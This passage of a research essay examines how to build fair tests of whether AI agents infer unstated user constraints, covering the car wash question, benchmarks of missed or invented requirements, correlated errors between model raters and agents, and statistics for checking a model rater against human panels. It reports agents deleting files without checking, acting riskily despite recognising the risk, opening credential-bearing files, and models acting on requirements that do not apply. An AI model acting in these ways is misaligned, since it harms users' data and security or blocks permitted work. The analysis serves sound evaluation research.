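| No profile | +23 points | +44 points |
| Random skill profiles | −19 points | −16 points |
| Profiles in the students' estimated proportions | +2 points | +5 points |

Without profiles, both models greatly overrated the students. If a model overrated home users by 23 points, a constraint that half of them recognise would pass a 70% threshold. Random profiles raised Gemini 3.0 Flash's rank correlation from 0.24 to 0.86, but both models now underrated the students. With realistic proportions, the average errors almost disappeared, though a typical error on a single question was 9 or 10 points. But Zhou and colleagues estimated those proportions from the same 536 students' answers,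 so this condition used human data that a builder would not have for a new scenario.

A builder could still borrow the idea by asking home users once what they know about their computers, such as whether deleted files can be recovered and whether their folders are backed up. The builder could then use the resulting profiles for every scenario about files. No published study appears to have tried this for agent constraints.

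Simpler methods helped less. Li, Chen and colleagues averaged each model's estimates over four prompts: one with no role and three that asked it to take the view of a weak, average or strong student. GPT-5's correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.47, which they attribute to averaging out noise, not to successful simulation. Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) has worked better. Zhou and colleagues cite work by Scarlatos and colleagues (2025) in which simulated students hardly responded to a numerical ability level in the prompt until the models were fine-tuned. Fine-tuning raised a score for how well they followed it from at most 0.04 to at least 0.73.

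*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes another remedy, still in development, in which a second model supervises the simulation and estimates how likely a person with a given background is to know a fact. The simulated person may then use the fact with that probability. This doesn't solve the problem for a builder, because the supervising model would have to estimate much the same share that the panel is supposed to measure.

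Free-text answers have a related weakness. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), models playing novices were more coherent, wordy and confident than real learners. The researchers suspect this is because the models learned from polished solutions, such as those in textbooks. A simulated home user might likewise answer the own-reading question with three sensible limits, where a real one would write "just get rid of the big ones".

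These exam studies all concern things that people can't do or don't know. But someone who forgets about backups may know what they are for. A profile of a person's knowledge can't predict that kind of lapse, and the car wash question depends entirely on it.

### The car wash question

In Wunderlich's test, 28.5% of 10,000 people chose to walk the 50 metres to the car wash, although anyone who owns a car knows that the car has to be there. The crowd company Rapidata collected the answers, giving people the question and two options with no further context. Opper, which ran the test in February 2026, sells access to language models. Its post about the test promotes its products and doesn't describe who the 10,000 people were.

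Wunderlich gave 53 models the same choice between walking and driving, and asked each for its reasons. When each model answered once, 42 chose to walk. When each answered ten times, five chose to drive every time and 33 never did. According to the post's table, 46 of the 53 models did worse than people, but according to its text, 48 did.

These results show that a model's own answers can be a poor substitute for a panel share. A builder who estimated the share from one model's repeated answers would get 0% from 33 models and 100% from five. Pooling all 530 answers gives 20%. GPT-5 chose "drive" seven times out of ten, which is close to the human figure, but nothing in the results suggests that it was modelling people's lapses.

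With 71.5% of people choosing "drive" and a sampling error under one point, the requirement would just pass a 70% threshold for being inferable. But someone can choose "drive" without having thought of the car. Perplexity's Sonar model chose it in its single attempt because walking burns calories and producing food uses energy. People may also choose it at random, or because they drive everywhere out of habit. If 10% of those who missed the requirement chose "drive" anyway, about 68% of the crowd noticed it. If half of them did, only 43% noticed it.

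The figure could also be too low. People answering a stranger's question have little reason to think hard about it, whereas somebody who wants to wash a car already has the car in mind. A user who gives an agent an instruction is likewise already thinking about their own task. On balance, the test supports the claim that most people would infer the requirement, but not that it is obvious to everyone. Asking people how they themselves read the question, and having them explain their choices, would resolve more than collecting another 10,000 answers.

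Wunderlich, who knew the answer, overestimated how many people would choose to drive, as the curse of knowledge would predict. Even after seeing the result, Wunderlich opens the post by saying that any human knows the answer instinctively. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* similarly tells its human readers that they most likely said "drive". A model that learns about people from such text could easily make the same overestimate. Wunderlich did not ask the models what share of people would choose to drive, although that would have directly tested whether they can predict people's answers.

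### Requirements that models miss or invent

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li and colleagues built the Heuristic Override Benchmark to measure how common such failures are. Its 500 prompts set a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, against an unstated requirement. The researchers ran each prompt ten times on each of 14 models. On the 142 basic scenarios in which the requirement applied, the models answered correctly 84.2% of the time, but accuracy varied with the type of requirement.

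| Type of requirement | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedure | The shop must be open | 81.7% |
| Scope | The petrol station must offer tyre repairs | 83.9% |
| Capability | A person on foot can't carry a sofa | 91.0% |
| Validity | A car with a flat tyre can't be driven | 93.3% |

In 19 scenarios with three versions of the same cue, accuracy was also lower with the strongest version (70.0%) than with the weakest (84.3%). A model could therefore miss a limit on an agent when the instruction emphasises something else, such as freeing as much space as possible. The comparison is loose, though, because the car wash trip fails without the car, whereas an agent that deletes files with no backup still frees up space.

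Li and colleagues also rewrote 141 prompts so that the requirement no longer applied. In one, the user is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, so they can walk. Average accuracy on these prompts was 73.9%. So some models that correctly answer "drive" may do so because they favour the cautious option, whether or not they have noticed the requirement.

The rewritten prompts are weak evidence on their own, because most changed more than the requirement, and the judge that graded the answers, Qwen3-32B, was unreliable. The judge's prompt included a description of the requirement or a note that it no longer applied. Two people regraded 300 answers without seeing the judge's grades. On the rewritten prompts, one agreed with the judge 87% of the time and the other 75%, compared with 89% to 97% on the other types of prompt. GPT-5.4 failed far more badly when its rubric stated a requirement that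 no longer applied.

Li and colleagues recommend reading the choice directly from the answer or giving the judge a separate rubric for each version. A builder can't fully follow this advice with own-reading answers, because they are free text. A model checking for mentions of backups may count vague answers as mentioning them.

Li and colleagues ran a cleaner test with the 100 pairs of scenarios that their human raters had approved. The scenarios in each pair differ by a small edit that removes the requirement. Ten models chose between two labelled options, so no judge was needed. When the requirement was absent, the models still chose the cautious action 12% to 39% of the time, compared with 10% for the raters. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement that applied, but it acted on an absent one 18% of the time. The raters' figures somewhat overstate their accuracy, because their own ratings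 decided which scenarios stayed in the set.

Like the models' strictness about consent, this tendency would lead a model rater to certify too many constraints. Prompts that encourage the model to look harder for unstated constraints can make this worse. When Li and colleagues told models to list the necessary conditions before answering, GPT-5.4 missed almost as many requirements as before, but it acted on absent ones five percentage points more often. When another prompt told models to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable, the rate at which DeepSeek R1 acted on absent requirements rose from 12% to about 43%.

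Newer models are better at noticing which constraints apply. In the July 2026 tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro distinguished the two versions of each pair about as well as the raters did. Models still had the most trouble with presence. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, they chose "drive" only 46% of the time on average. Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, says the original car wash question is no longer a useful test because models have since learned the answer. As models improve, their accuracy on such questions should approach 100%, but people will still overlook that the car has to be there.

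The human ratings also revealed a requirement that people don't know about. One of the scenarios Claude had drafted depended on the post office's rules about passport appointments. The raters chose to walk to the post office however the text was worded, and the researchers dropped the scenario because the rules are not common knowledge.

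## The circularity of using models to certify what models should infer

A rater that overestimates what people notice makes a test unfair to any agent. Because the agent is a language model too, the rater's mistakes can favour agents that resemble it. If people would infer a constraint but both models overlook it, the rater will leave it out of the test, and the agent's failure to infer it won't lower its score. The rater will also approve constraints that models tend to read into requests but people don't, and the builder will then mark down agents that understand the request as a person would.

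### What shared mistakes do to a score

Suppose a builder has 100 candidate constraints, of which people would infer 70. The agent misses 20 of the 70, so its true failure rate is 29%. The model rater wrongly rejects 20 of the 70, which leaves 50 in the test. The agent's measured failure rate then depends on how many of the constraints it misses are also ones the rater rejected.

| Constraints that both get wrong | Failures left in the test | Failure rate shown |
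|---|---|---|
| 5.7 (expected if errors are independent) | 14.3 of 50 | 29% |
| 15 | 5 of 50 | 10% |
| 20 | 0 of 50 | 0% |

If the rater's errors are independent of the agent's, they make the test shorter but leave the measured failure rate correct, whereas if the two share all 20 errors, the agent appears to have no failures.

For the cases in between, let *p* be the error rate, which is the same for the rater and the agent, and let φ be the correlation between their errors.

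1. The share of constraints that both get wrong is *p*² + φ*p*(1 − *p*).
2. The failures left in the test are *p* minus that share, out of the 1 − *p* of constraints that the rater accepts.
3. Dividing one by the other gives a failure rate of *p*(1 − φ).

In the middle row of the table φ is 0.65, so the test shows only 35% of the true rate.

Comparisons between agents are distorted more. Suppose a second agent also misses 20 of the 70 constraints that people would infer, but independently of the rater. Of the 30 constraints that people would not infer, the rater wrongly accepts ten. The first agent respects all ten, and the second, like most people, respects none. The test now has 60 constraints, and the first agent fails 5 of them (8%) while the second fails about 24 (40%), even though the two are equally good at inferring what people would infer.

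Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) produced this effect with real search systems in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*. They took 60 systems from a 2024 evaluation campaign whose results had been graded by both people and Umbrela, a model-based evaluator. The two sets of grades disagreed about which system was better in 8% of pairs. When they re-sorted every system's results by Umbrela's grades and scored them again, disagreement rose to 18%. Twelve systems then scored above 0.95 out of 1 by Umbrela's grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 by people's.

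The re-sorting did improve the results by human standards, but Umbrela overstated the improvement. The same could happen with agents. A developer might sensibly add a model that checks each action for unstated limits, and the agent's score would become unreliable if the test's builder had used the same model as the rater.

### Models in the construction of existing tests

Models already write scenarios, make them harder and filter them, even where people ultimately decide what is fair. In machine translation, this kind of involvement can distort a ranking. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had models write the texts for a translation test and grade the translations. Each model ranked itself first, contrary to the consensus of the others. Writing the texts and grading the translations each introduced some bias, and doing both increased it.

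For Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's test, a planning model drafted each scenario from a library of 303 iPhone actions and a description of a user. A second model, from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, attempted the task. If it succeeded, the planner studied the attempt and made the scenario harder, for example by adding a timing constraint or a verification step. This repeated until the second model failed or the loop reached its limit. An author then revised the draft, and two independent experts checked that an agent could discover the requirements, that the requirements reflected shared expectations rather than the author's quirks, and that the pass conditions were objective. The reviewers had to be unanimous. A scenario stayed in the test only if at least one frontier model scored 70% or less on it and at least one scored 100%.

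The expert review guards against constraints that only models would recognise. Some such guard is necessary, because making a scenario harder until a model fails can produce constraints that people would not infer. But the experts answer something close to a verdict question, with the constraint in front of them, and there are only two of them. Even if they judged as two randomly chosen users would, there would be a 36% chance that both accepted a constraint that 60% of people recognise.

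One published scenario shows how hard it is to judge whether a constraint can be inferred. A user asks an assistant to connect a colleague's AirPods so they can each wear one and listen to a podcast. To pass, the agent must also switch on mono audio and centre the left-right balance, because each listener would otherwise hear only one channel. The reasoning is sound, and in an attempt that Sirdeshmukh and Wetter print, a model inferred the need for mono audio, but many people who share earphones have probably never heard of the setting.

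The last filter keeps a scenario only if at least one model passes it, and reviewers can't restore what it removes. The rule is useful because a scenario that no model can pass may be broken. But it also removes any scenario with a limit that every frontier model misses, even if 95 in 100 people would infer it. A builder could keep the safeguard and avoid this problem by letting a person's success count as a pass.

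The rule that at least one model must fail has the opposite effect, since it discards scenarios that every model handles well. The best agent's pass rate of 48.3% is therefore not an estimate of how often agents respect the limits people would infer, and the published results don't show whether it is too high or too low.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter answer a charge of circularity about the simulated phone, which Claude Opus 4.5 operates. They argue that the simulator only carries out written rules and never sees the requirements. This is convincing, and Opus 4.5 came third of the 16 agents, so it had no obvious advantage. Their argument doesn't cover the models that drafted and filtered the scenarios.

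For *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted 48 tasks from two existing tests, had GPT-5.6 Sol draft six less complete versions of each, and reviewed the drafts themselves. One version leaves out the restrictions on what the agent may do, but the scoring still enforces them. Five models, each running in four different software harnesses, finished this version of the tasks in 77.5% of runs and obeyed the missing restrictions in 4.7%, but no run did both. When the request stated the restrictions, the agents obeyed them 98.7% of the time.

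A success rate of zero for every system could mean that the models share a blind spot, but it could equally mean that nobody could have inferred the limits. One of the scheduling tasks points to the second explanation. Its full version forbids the agent from opening protected profiles and validation packets, and the tool descriptions warn that these expose account details and credentials. The incomplete version drops both the ban and the warnings and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful", so an agent that opens a validation packet is following the user's instructions.

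Huang and colleagues' review was not meant to establish whether the missing limit could be inferred. They instructed the drafting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to compare the request with the tools' names, descriptions and outputs so that no other part of the task would reveal the missing information. This makes sense for studying what happens when users leave things out, which is how they present their work, and they advise users to state restrictions explicitly. But it also removes the clues from which a person might have inferred the limit. GPT-5.6 Sol also took the test, and there is no sign that it favoured itself, since it came fourth of the five models on the incomplete versions.

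Human reviewers can also defer too readily to model drafts. Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw a model's answer before giving their own tended to adopt it, even when it was demonstrably wrong. They suggest planting errors among the drafts to check whether reviewers are still paying attention. For unstated constraints, a builder could also have reviewers write down the limits they see in a request before showing them the hidden requirement in the model's draft.

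### How often models make the same mistakes

The size of the distortion depends on how often models make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. In a second collection, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking.

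Some wrong answers are tempting, and people might choose them too. The bigger worry for a test builder is that the more accurate two models were, the more their mistakes coincided, even if different companies had built them on different designs. When Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for the rest, the key overstated the accuracy of weaker models and understated that of stronger ones. A model rater could likewise give a better agent no credit for respecting limits that the rater had missed.

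These questions have correct answers that don't depend on what people think. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tests something closer to inferability, because a human panel defines the correct answers. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and a model's answer counted as wrong if it differed from the most common human label.

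The errors of two models had an average correlation of 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. A filter that keeps a pair only if at least one model gets it right would delete all 51. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

In about half of their unanimous mistakes, Kohli's models labeled a pair a contradiction when most people did not, although people labeled only 16.5% of the pairs contradictions. If models share a tendency to label contradictions more readily than people do, they may also treat a request as ruling out more than people would, and using a model as the rater would build that tendency into the test.

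Language models can repeat the mistakes of a rater with a different design. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with two "decision models", which write no text and only give probabilities for a fixed set of answers. The test used items that people had already rated. The language models repeated 96.0% of the 84 mistakes on graded scales about which one decision model, Jev, had been most confident. The expected figure was 50.3%, based on how often they gave the same wrong answer to similar items. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated nearly as many mistakes.

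Some of these shared "errors" may not be errors. Of Jev's most confident mistakes, 72 were on items with several human raters, and those raters had disagreed with one another on 62 of them. Rao and Callison-Burch also suspect that the human raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out. If they are right, the case resembles an unstated constraint, because people relied on an understanding that was not in the text and the models missed it together. However, the researchers found this explanation by looking through the mistakes afterwards, and it doesn't fit the Decider well.

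### Choosing a rater from another developer

An obvious precaution is to use a rater from a different developer than the agent's. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of model-made labels for online shopping, gives the most favourable evidence for this. Across its 21 judges, some of which were the same model with a different prompt, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The gap was much smaller in Kohli's data, with correlations of about 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them, and the three most similar pairs of models all came from different developers.

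The formula *p*(1 − φ) translates these correlations into scores for the agent in the illustration, whose true failure rate is 29%.

| Rater and agent | Correlation of errors | Failure rate shown |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 29% |
| Different families (SynthAVE) | 0.34 | 19% |
| Different families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 17% |
| Same family (Kohli) | 0.44 | 16% |
| Same family (SynthAVE) | 0.53 | 13% |
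| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (Kohli) | 0.60 | 11% |

By this estimate, switching to a model from another developer recovers between one and six of the missing points and leaves at least ten. It costs nothing, so a builder should do it anyway. But the correlations come from models all doing the same task, whereas a rater judges a constraint and an agent carries out an instruction, so their errors may coincide less.

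Pooling several models' judgments doesn't solve the problem either. If *k* raters' errors have an average correlation of φ, they are worth about *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ) independent raters. Kohli's nine models were worth 2.2, and a panel with only the best model from each developer was worth 1.9. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. By comparison, ten people sampled from the human labels were worth four to six independent raters. The models in Strimling and colleagues' study of manners also shared many of their errors, so the pattern is not limited to judging sentences.

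Knowing which models err together doesn't help much either. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, studied 18 models from six families and found that judges were more likely to approve wrong answers from models whose mistakes resembled their own. Weighting three judges by both accuracy and independence improved on a simple majority vote by 3.5 percentage points, but weighting them by accuracy alone gained 3.4.

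### Whether the justification is circular by construction

So far the objection has been a matter of degree. Its strongest form is that no measurement could validate a model rater, because one model's opinion can never justify another's. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue for this position in general, without discussing inferability.

They start from the philosophical notion of warrant, the grounds that entitle someone to accept a statement. They define a statement as warranted if a chain of admissible inferences connects it to observations. A further step adds warrant only if it brings in new observations or new, independently verified rules of inference. They use the term "semantic laundering" for cases where a statement gains a higher status without either, such as when a system passes a question to a second model and stores the reply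 as an observation.

Their theorem rests on three assumptions about such a system:

1. It treats the statements of models and the results of tools as interchangeable.
2. It accepts any tool's result as an observation, even if the tool is itself a language model.
3. It lets statements written by models influence which statements it accepts.

They conclude that circular justification is unavoidable under these assumptions. A better model would not help, because even a perfect one produces statements rather than observations. When one model judges another, the justification is "circular by construction".

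The argument does identify a real mistake. Suppose a model estimates that 85 of 100 home users would think to spare files that have no backup. If the builder records this as a panel share of 85%, as though 85 people had said so, the figure will seem more authoritative than it is.

But the model's figure is a claim about people, so their answers can show it to be false. If the builder asks 100 home users the own-reading question and 40 of them mention backups, the model was wrong. By Romanchuk and Bondar's definitions, those answers are new observations and so add warrant. The second assumption also fails for a builder who labels the model's figures as predictions and keeps them separate from panel results.

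Romanchuk and Bondar could reply that checking 100 constraints reveals nothing about the next one, which no panel has judged. Their rules would class a model's statement as weak evidence whatever the model's record. That seems too strict, because the same rules would class tomorrow's weather forecast as weak evidence, even from a service whose forecasts usually come true, since nobody has observed tomorrow's weather either.

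The theorem also treats two models as a single process because both produce statements, with little argument for that step. Researchers can measure whether two models fail together, and Kohli's correlations are well above zero but well below one.

This reply only works if the human check could reveal a shared blind spot, and one natural way of checking could not. In the illustration, a builder might ask people only about the 50 inferable constraints that the rater accepted. People would confirm all 50, and the rater would seem perfect even though it had rejected 20 good constraints. A random sample of 25 of the 50 rejected candidates would turn up about ten of those mistakes. Neither list includes constraints that no model drafted, and people can only supply those if asked what constraints they see.

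### Knowing a limit and acting on it

A second reply is that the rater and the agent may be the same model but need not fail on the same constraints. The rater only has to recognise a constraint when asked about it, while the agent has to recognise it unprompted during another task and then act on it. Llama-3.1-70B showed such a gap in Choi and colleagues' experiment, where it inferred that a user wanted several objects but usually handed over one.

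*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* measures the gap on 328 cases in which an agent had done something risky with simulated tools. The researchers turned each case into three tests for models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

- **Knowledge:** the model read a short summary and said whether the action was risky. In one, a user with a nearly full disk asked for help freeing up space, and the agent deleted files without checking whether they mattered. Every model passed more than 98% of these tests.
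- **Identification:** the model read the full record of what the agent had done and again said whether it was risky. The average pass rate was 78.2%, with a range from 60.3% to 88.4%.
- **Execution:** the model took over as the agent just before the risky step. It acted safely in 13.3% of cases on average, and the best model managed 25.6%.

With a gap this wide, blind spots shared by the rater and the agent would barely lower the measured failure rate. Suppose the rater rejects the 21.8% of limits that models failed to identify from the record, and the agent breaks all of them. The measured rate would still be 83% on the remaining limits, compared with a true rate of 86.7% on all limits.

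The true gap between identifying a risk and avoiding it is probably smaller. The researchers built their cases from runs in which agents had already misbehaved, so the 13.3% figure is weak evidence about ordinary tasks. To pass, an action also had to receive the highest of four safety grades from a model-based evaluator. The models are now old, although the gap was no narrower for the more capable ones.

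A follow-up experiment supports the idea that the agents had knowledge they weren't using. The researchers had the same underlying model restate the situation in general terms, review each proposed action, and reject the risky ones. GPT-4o's pass rate on the execution test rose from 9.1% to 72.3%. A model also scored the results, so some of that gain may reflect two models agreeing with each other, as with the search systems that used Umbrela's grades.

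Part of the drop between the first two tests may come from hints in the summaries. A summary that mentions deleting files "without checking" already points to the problem, so a rater that sees it will recognise more limits than a home user would.

The gap between what models know and how they act therefore doesn't prevent a model rater from certifying constraints that only models recognise. Every case in the knowledge test was risky, so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100%, and a rater with the same habit would certify nearly every constraint. If only 40 in 100 home users would think of backups, the rater would still accept that constraint, the agent would forget it, and the agent would lose marks for failing to infer something that most users would also have missed.

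## How to check a model rater against a human panel

A builder has to ask users to find out whether a model rates constraints as inferable when most users would miss them. The users' answers can correct the model's average, but not its verdicts on individual constraints. Before relying on those verdicts, the builder has to show that they match a human panel's, one constraint at a time, on constraints like those the model will rate. No published study appears to have done this for constraints on AI agents. Some agent tests report agreement between models and people, but on other questions.

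### What the published agreement figures measure

Ji and colleagues report close agreement between a model and a person in their test of coding agents. When an agent stopped without acting, DeepSeek-v4-flash judged from its final message whether it had asked a question, refused, or deferred, for instance by describing a plan. One person labelled 100 of these messages without seeing the model's labels and found seven unclear. On the other 93, the two agreed 85 times, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86.

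Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The person and the model agreed on 85 of 93 messages, or 91%. The person used the three labels 51, 26 and 16 times and the model used them 45, 28 and 20 times, so if both had labelled at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on 39% of messages. Kappa is therefore (0.914 − 0.387)/(1 − 0.387) = 0.86. This slightly overstates the agreement because it leaves out the seven unclear messages, all of which the model labelled as deferring.

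This shows that a model can read an agent's message much as a person does, but it has no bearing on whether people would infer the boundaries in the test. Ji and colleagues based some of those boundaries on an engineer's mistaken deletion of GitLab's production database in 2017. If anything, that incident is evidence that people can overlook such boundaries.

ToolEmu (Ruan and colleagues, 2023) tests agents by having a language model simulate their tools. Its automatic safety grader agreed with human graders about as well as the human graders agreed with one another. The models are long out of date, and the graders judged whether an agent's recorded actions were risky rather than what a request implied. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter also report that people agreed with their model grader, but they give no figure.

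### Errors on either side of the threshold

In the earlier worked example, people and a model both judged 100 constraints. People accepted 68, the model accepted 80, and they gave the same verdict on 80. Kappa is 0.49, but it treats the model's two kinds of mistake alike. A builder should report them separately, because accepting a constraint that people rejected makes the test unfair, while rejecting one that people accepted makes it incomplete.

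| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False certification rate | 16 of the 32 constraints that people reject | 50% |
| False rejection rate | 4 of the 68 that people accept | 6% |
| Unfair share of the finished test | 16 of the 80 that the model accepts | 20% |

The unfair share depends on the model and on the proportion of candidate constraints that people would infer. If people would infer only 40 of the next 100 candidates and the model's two error rates stayed the same, 44% of the constraints it accepted would be unfair.

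To be 95% confident that the false certification rate is below 10%, a builder needs at least 29 constraints that people reject, with no mistakes by the model. With one mistake, the minimum rises to 46. If people reject about a third of the candidates, as in the example, the panel has to judge about 90 to find 29 that people reject.

If the model predicts panel shares, the builder can also check whether the predictions are calibrated. Among constraints for which the model predicts 70% to 80%, the average panel share should be about 75%. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) measures calibration by the slope of human answers against model answers, which should be close to 1. The slope alone can't detect a constant error, though. If the true shares of two constraints are 60% and 80% and the model predicts 75% and 95%, the slope is 1, but the first constraint wrongly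 passes a 70% threshold. The builder could fix this by requiring a prediction of at least 85%, if a fresh set of human ratings confirms the new cut-off.

Besides calibration, the builder needs to know the model's typical error on a single constraint. If the average share were 68%, a model that predicted 68% for every constraint would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them.

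### How many raters each constraint needs

A panel share is itself an estimate. If 70% of the population recognise a constraint, the standard error of the share is √(0.7 × 0.3/*n*), which is about 14 points with 10 raters and 7 with 40. With a threshold of 70%, small panels often make the wrong decision:

| True share | Wrong decision | Panel of 10 | Panel of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Certifies the constraint | 38% | 13% |
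| 80% | Rejects the constraint | 12% | 4% |

Variation between human panels limits how well any model can appear to do. If 60% of people would judge a constraint inferable, two panels of ten would reach the same decision on it only 53% of the time, and a model given the true share would agree with either panel 62% of the time. A fair check therefore compares the model's agreement with a panel to the agreement between two panels of the same size.

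The builder can also subtract the panel's noise from the model's apparent error. Suppose the model's predictions differ from the shares of 40-person panels by a root mean square of 15 points, and sampling alone would account for 7. The model's own error is then about √(15² − 7²), or 13 points.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's test has 205 scenarios. With one constraint in each and 40 raters per constraint, a full panel would need 8,200 judgments. That would cost about $4,800 at the pay and pace assumed earlier, though an open question probably takes longer than a minute, which would raise the cost. If each person judged ten scenarios, the builder would have to recruit 820 people.

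Checking a model requires human ratings for only a random sample of the constraints, and some of those need few raters. If two or fewer of the first ten people recognise a constraint, the true share of people who would recognise it is very unlikely to be 70%, because a true share of 70% would produce a result that low only 0.2% of the time. The builder can stop there and use the remaining raters on closer cases. Measuring calibration also takes fewer people per constraint than measuring error rates, because calibration is averaged over many constraints.

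### Testing whether a model can replace one rater

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) gives a formal rule for deciding when a model may replace human raters. The rule requires at least three people and usually 50 to 100 randomly chosen items.

1. Set one person aside. For each item, count how many of the other people gave the same answer as the model, and how many gave the same answer as the person set aside.
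2. Give the model a point on each item where it matches at least as many of the others as the person does. Give the person points by the same rule, so that both score when they tie.
3. Test whether the model's share of the points is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance for the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.1 if the people are crowd workers, 0.15 if they are skilled and 0.2 if they are experts.
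4. Repeat this with each person set aside in turn, with a statistical correction for running several tests.
5. Pass the model if it beats at least half of the people.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some prompt. The models are now old, but the rule has a flaw for judging inferability that newer models won't fix. Calderon and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no answers, the best possible model gives the majority answer on every item. Suppose 60% of people recognise the backup constraint. A model that says "yes" matches a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, while two randomly chosen people match only 52% of the time. The model therefore tends to beat the people it is compared with, even though its answer is wrong if a constraint counts as inferable only when at least 70% of people recognise it.

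Having the model predict a share is of limited help, because the test can still be easy to pass. For numerical ratings, the test measures how far an answer is from the other people's ratings, and the best answer is their mean. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, that mean is the share of the panel that said "yes". But on a constraint that 60% of a large panel recognise, any prediction from 20% to 100% is at least as close to the panel's answers as any one person's yes or no. Beating individuals was also a weak test in the study of manners, where GPT-4.5 did better than nearly every participant but was equivalent to only about six of them.

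The original test compares the model with each person across many items, but in many projects each person rates only a few. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the ratings alone, without comparing the model with each person. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human ratings of each, replaces one of the three with the model's, and measures how much this changes agreement among raters. A model passes if we can be confident that the replacement raises disagreement by no more than 10%. About 100 items are often enough.

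Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 35% of 201 pairings with a standard prompt and in 47% with the best prompt for each. The result depended more on the task than on the model. For example, every model passed on restaurant reviews and none passed on persuasiveness. On a set of images with known correct labels, eight of the nine model-and-prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

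In 49 of the 71 passes with the standard prompt, the model's ratings raised the agreement among raters. Higher agreement is usually welcome, but a model that always gives the majority answer would also raise it. Omar and colleagues describe a stricter version of the test that fails a model for raising agreement too much, which suits panel shares better. Neither version compares the distributions of model and human answers, and they leave that comparison to future work.

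They advise against using the test when human agreement, corrected for chance, is below 0.2, because even random answers can pass when agreement is below 0.1. This rule makes sense when each item has one right answer, but it could exclude good data on inferability. If 70% of people recognised each constraint in a set, their agreement would be no better than chance, even though the share who recognised each constraint would be well defined.

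A model can also pass with a mixed panel but fail with some of the groups in it. In a dataset on conversation safety, four models passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all the raters, but only one passed in each of 13 demographic groups. A builder who certifies constraints for home users should check the model against home users alone.

### When yes and no are both defensible

These tests treat each rating as the rater's settled view, but a verdict question can force someone who finds both answers reasonable to pick one. Suppose 100 people judge whether an assistant could reasonably have inferred the backup constraint. Fifty think only "yes" is defensible, 20 think only "no" is, and 30 would accept either. If those 30 choose "yes", 80% of the answers are "yes" and the constraint passes a 70% threshold. If they choose "no", only 50% are "yes" and it fails.

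*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows why forcing raters to answer yes or no matters when choosing a model. People and models may lean in opposite directions when torn, so a model can see a constraint just as people do and still give a different answer. Even with careful raters, yes-or-no answers can't show how many people think the constraint can be inferred, how many think it can't, and how many are torn.

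In one set of toxicity ratings, people could choose only one option for each comment, and the published data combine "not toxic" with "hard to say". Guerdan and colleagues therefore had to assume what share of the people in that combined group would also have accepted "toxic". Of the five models they compared, Claude Sonnet 3.5 came closest to people's decisions if the share was 20% or less, and Mistral Small came closest if it was 30% or more. The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine models. Models chosen using forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than models chosen using ratings that allowed several answers.

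The simplest remedy is to add the option "either answer is defensible". In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item with such an option was as useful for choosing a model as three without it. One rating is still too few to settle an individual item, since decisions based on one person's rating differed from the whole population's on 30% of items. The builder should probably not count "either" answers towards the threshold, because it would be unfair to mark an agent down for a reading that people find defensible.

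The own-reading question lets people answer without choosing between two options. Coders need a third option too, or they will have to pick one of the two when an answer is vague. They also shouldn't know what the model predicted.

### A design for unstated constraints

The builder should fix the threshold, the acceptable error rates, the model and its prompt before collecting any human answers, or else set aside some of those answers for choosing the prompt. The constraints should be a random sample of all candidates, including those the model rejects.

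Each person first answers the own-reading question for a few scenarios, seeing only the request and what the agent's tools would show. The builder should not name any constraint until the person has answered for every scenario. Someone who has just read about backups in one scenario will look for them in the next, so their later answers would reflect what they had learned about the test.

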